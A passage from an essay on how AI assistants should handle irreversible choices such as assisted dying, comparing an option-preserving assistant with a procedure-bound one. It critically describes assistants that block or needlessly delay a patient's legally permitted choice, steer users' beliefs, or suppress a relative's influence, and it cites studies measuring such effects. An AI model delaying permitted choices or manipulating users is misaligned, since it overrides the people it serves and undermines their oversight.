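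Now suppose the agent learned mostly from conversations with people in crisis, and starts by assuming that half of such requests are mistaken. After the same two approvals, it still estimates the chance of a mistake at about 11%, and it blocks her if *A* is more than about eight times *R*. Many people would accept a ratio of eight, so she would lose her choice because of other people's conversations with the agent.

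The procedure-bound assistant makes none of these calculations. It adds no delay of its own to a request for an assisted death, because the message begins a legal process that already includes a wait, independent doctors and a record. It checks only that it has her words right. It is less clever than the assistance-game agent and will never catch a mistake that both doctors miss, but she can know beforehand what it will do.

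### The same assistant with a user in crisis

A different user tells the procedure-bound assistant that he wants to end his life. He has no assessed request and no doctor is involved. A designer who applied the rule mechanically might have the assistant wait a day and then stand aside, but that would be a disastrous misreading of the rule.

When a user talks about harming himself, the assistant should respond immediately. It should stay in the conversation, take what he says seriously, ask whether he is in danger now, and help him reach a crisis line, emergency services or someone who can be with him. It should refuse any help with self-harm, however long he waits or however often he asks. If his life is in immediate danger and the system can alert people who can reach him, the assistant should alert them, as soft paternalism allows.

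The assistant's part ends when people take over his care, rather than after a fixed time. It has no power to declare him fit to decide, and it should not try to keep controlling his messages or movements for weeks afterwards. If the Jersey patient went into crisis between her two assessments, the assistant would get her urgent help too but leave her appointments in place, so that she and her doctors could decide later whether to continue.

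### A procedure that keeps growing

An assistant that still values keeping options open will use any freedom the rule allows to delay the choice. It could ask one more question, look for a more suitable independent human, or treat each small step as a separate irreversible choice. A two-day hold on each of the six requests in Jersey's process would add 12 days to a minimum of 14. If 2.5% of patients die or lose capacity each day, as in the earlier model, about 26% would lose the choice during those 12 days.

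Heitzig and Potham prove that their assistant would bind itself in advance, if it could, to the policy it would have chosen anyway. If that policy is to block the patient's choice, the commitment only makes the block more predictable.

It would be better to enforce the time limit with software outside the model. Each decision gets only one timer, and the message goes out by default when the timer ends. To extend the delay, the assistant would have to break a rule openly. The designer could also drop the option-preserving objective for these choices, which would remove the assistant's reason to exceed the limit.

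### Steering the person during the wait

A waiting period doesn't prevent an assistant from unfairly changing the user's mind before it ends. The best evidence on this risk comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or take over actions that should express the user's own values.

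Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 5% of health conversations and about 8% of relationship conversations, compared with under 1% of software conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the problems were more common among vulnerable users.

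Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying, for example, "it wasn't me". A patient's request for an assisted death should therefore be in her own words. In other conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' false beliefs. An assistant could similarly confirm a patient's belief that she is a burden to her family. The danger that an assistant will talk people out of a settled choice therefore comes with a risk that it will talk them into a choice they haven't settled on.

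User ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not reliably give lower scores to answers with that potential. They mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what the user does next. Several of them work at Anthropic, which had little commercial reason to exaggerate these findings.

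A designer can limit the assistant to answering questions and passing on information from the Service, and forbid it to bring up the subject first or comment on whether the patient's reasons are good. The independent human should be able to read the conversation if the patient agrees. Statistics would help less, because researchers would need about 430 patients with the assistant and 430 without it to tell whether it had doubled the withdrawal rate from 5% to 10%, and a small island would take many years to have that many patients.

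### Independence and accountability

The assistant has to call in a human reviewer, because a second copy of the same model may share all its blind spots. The reviewer also needs to hear from the user directly. If the assistant writes the summary and arranges the conversation, the reviewer will see the assistant's mistakes before hearing from the user.

A fair objection is that no judge reviews what an assistant does. A patient in Jersey can appeal against a doctor's refusal, but a user whose message never arrived has no one to appeal to. The procedure-bound design partly answers this by leaving the assistant nothing to decide, including whether the user has capacity. The user can then only complain that it informed her inaccurately, missed the time limit or failed to send the message. A log can settle those complaints if the user can see it and someone outside the company can act on it.

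The log itself is a risk because it might hold months of remarks about wanting to die, including those from her worst nights, and a relative could use them in court. Noelia Castillo's father relied on a single handwritten note. The log should record only what the assistant did and when, and leave out what she said.

### Relatives and other bystanders

An assistant that serves one person well can harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 small grid worlds. They tested one assistant that maximized the user's empowerment and another that inferred the user's goal, and measured how much less influence the bystander had with each than with an assistant that acted randomly.

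When assistants could move any obstacle and freeze the bystander for three steps, the empowerment maximizer reduced the bystander's influence in 27% of the worlds and the goal-inferring assistant did so in 96%. These were the lowest and highest rates across all the combinations of objective and abilities. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal.

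Grid worlds are much simpler than a family, but the result still raises a concern about assistance games. The objective that defers most readily to the patient may do the most harm to her sister. An assistant that had correctly inferred the patient's wish might filter out the sister's calls, or hide from the sister the date of an approval she has a legal right to challenge.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 worlds where the ordinary empowerment maximizer had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved less, and somebody had to decide how much each person counted. For assisted dying, the law already settles part of that question by giving certain relatives a right of appeal but no veto. The assistant can follow the law by not interfering with other people's messages or legal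 rights. It also should not recruit the sister to change the patient's mind without asking the patient.

### Who sets the trigger and the clock

Somebody still has to decide which choices count as irreversible, how long the assistant may delay them and what counts as a sign of crisis. These are judgments about which harms matter, so the critics are right that the design is not purely procedural. Eligibility criteria in assisted-dying laws also involve such judgments, and the assistant's rules, like those criteria, should be public and fixed in advance.

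Even good detection software will often flag the wrong people. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves somebody who urgently needs help, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. About three of every four people it flags will not need urgent help. So the first response to a flag should do little harm to someone who didn't need it, such as asking directly how the person is and offering help, rather than freezing their outgoing messages.

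For choices that no law regulates, such as deleting the only copy of a family archive, users could set the length of the delay in a calm moment, within published limits. The assistant could let them lengthen it immediately but make them wait before shortening it. Where a legislature has set a waiting period, the developer should not add another. At the rate used above, about 7% of patients would lose their choice even with a three-day hold on the first message, without any doctor having seen them.
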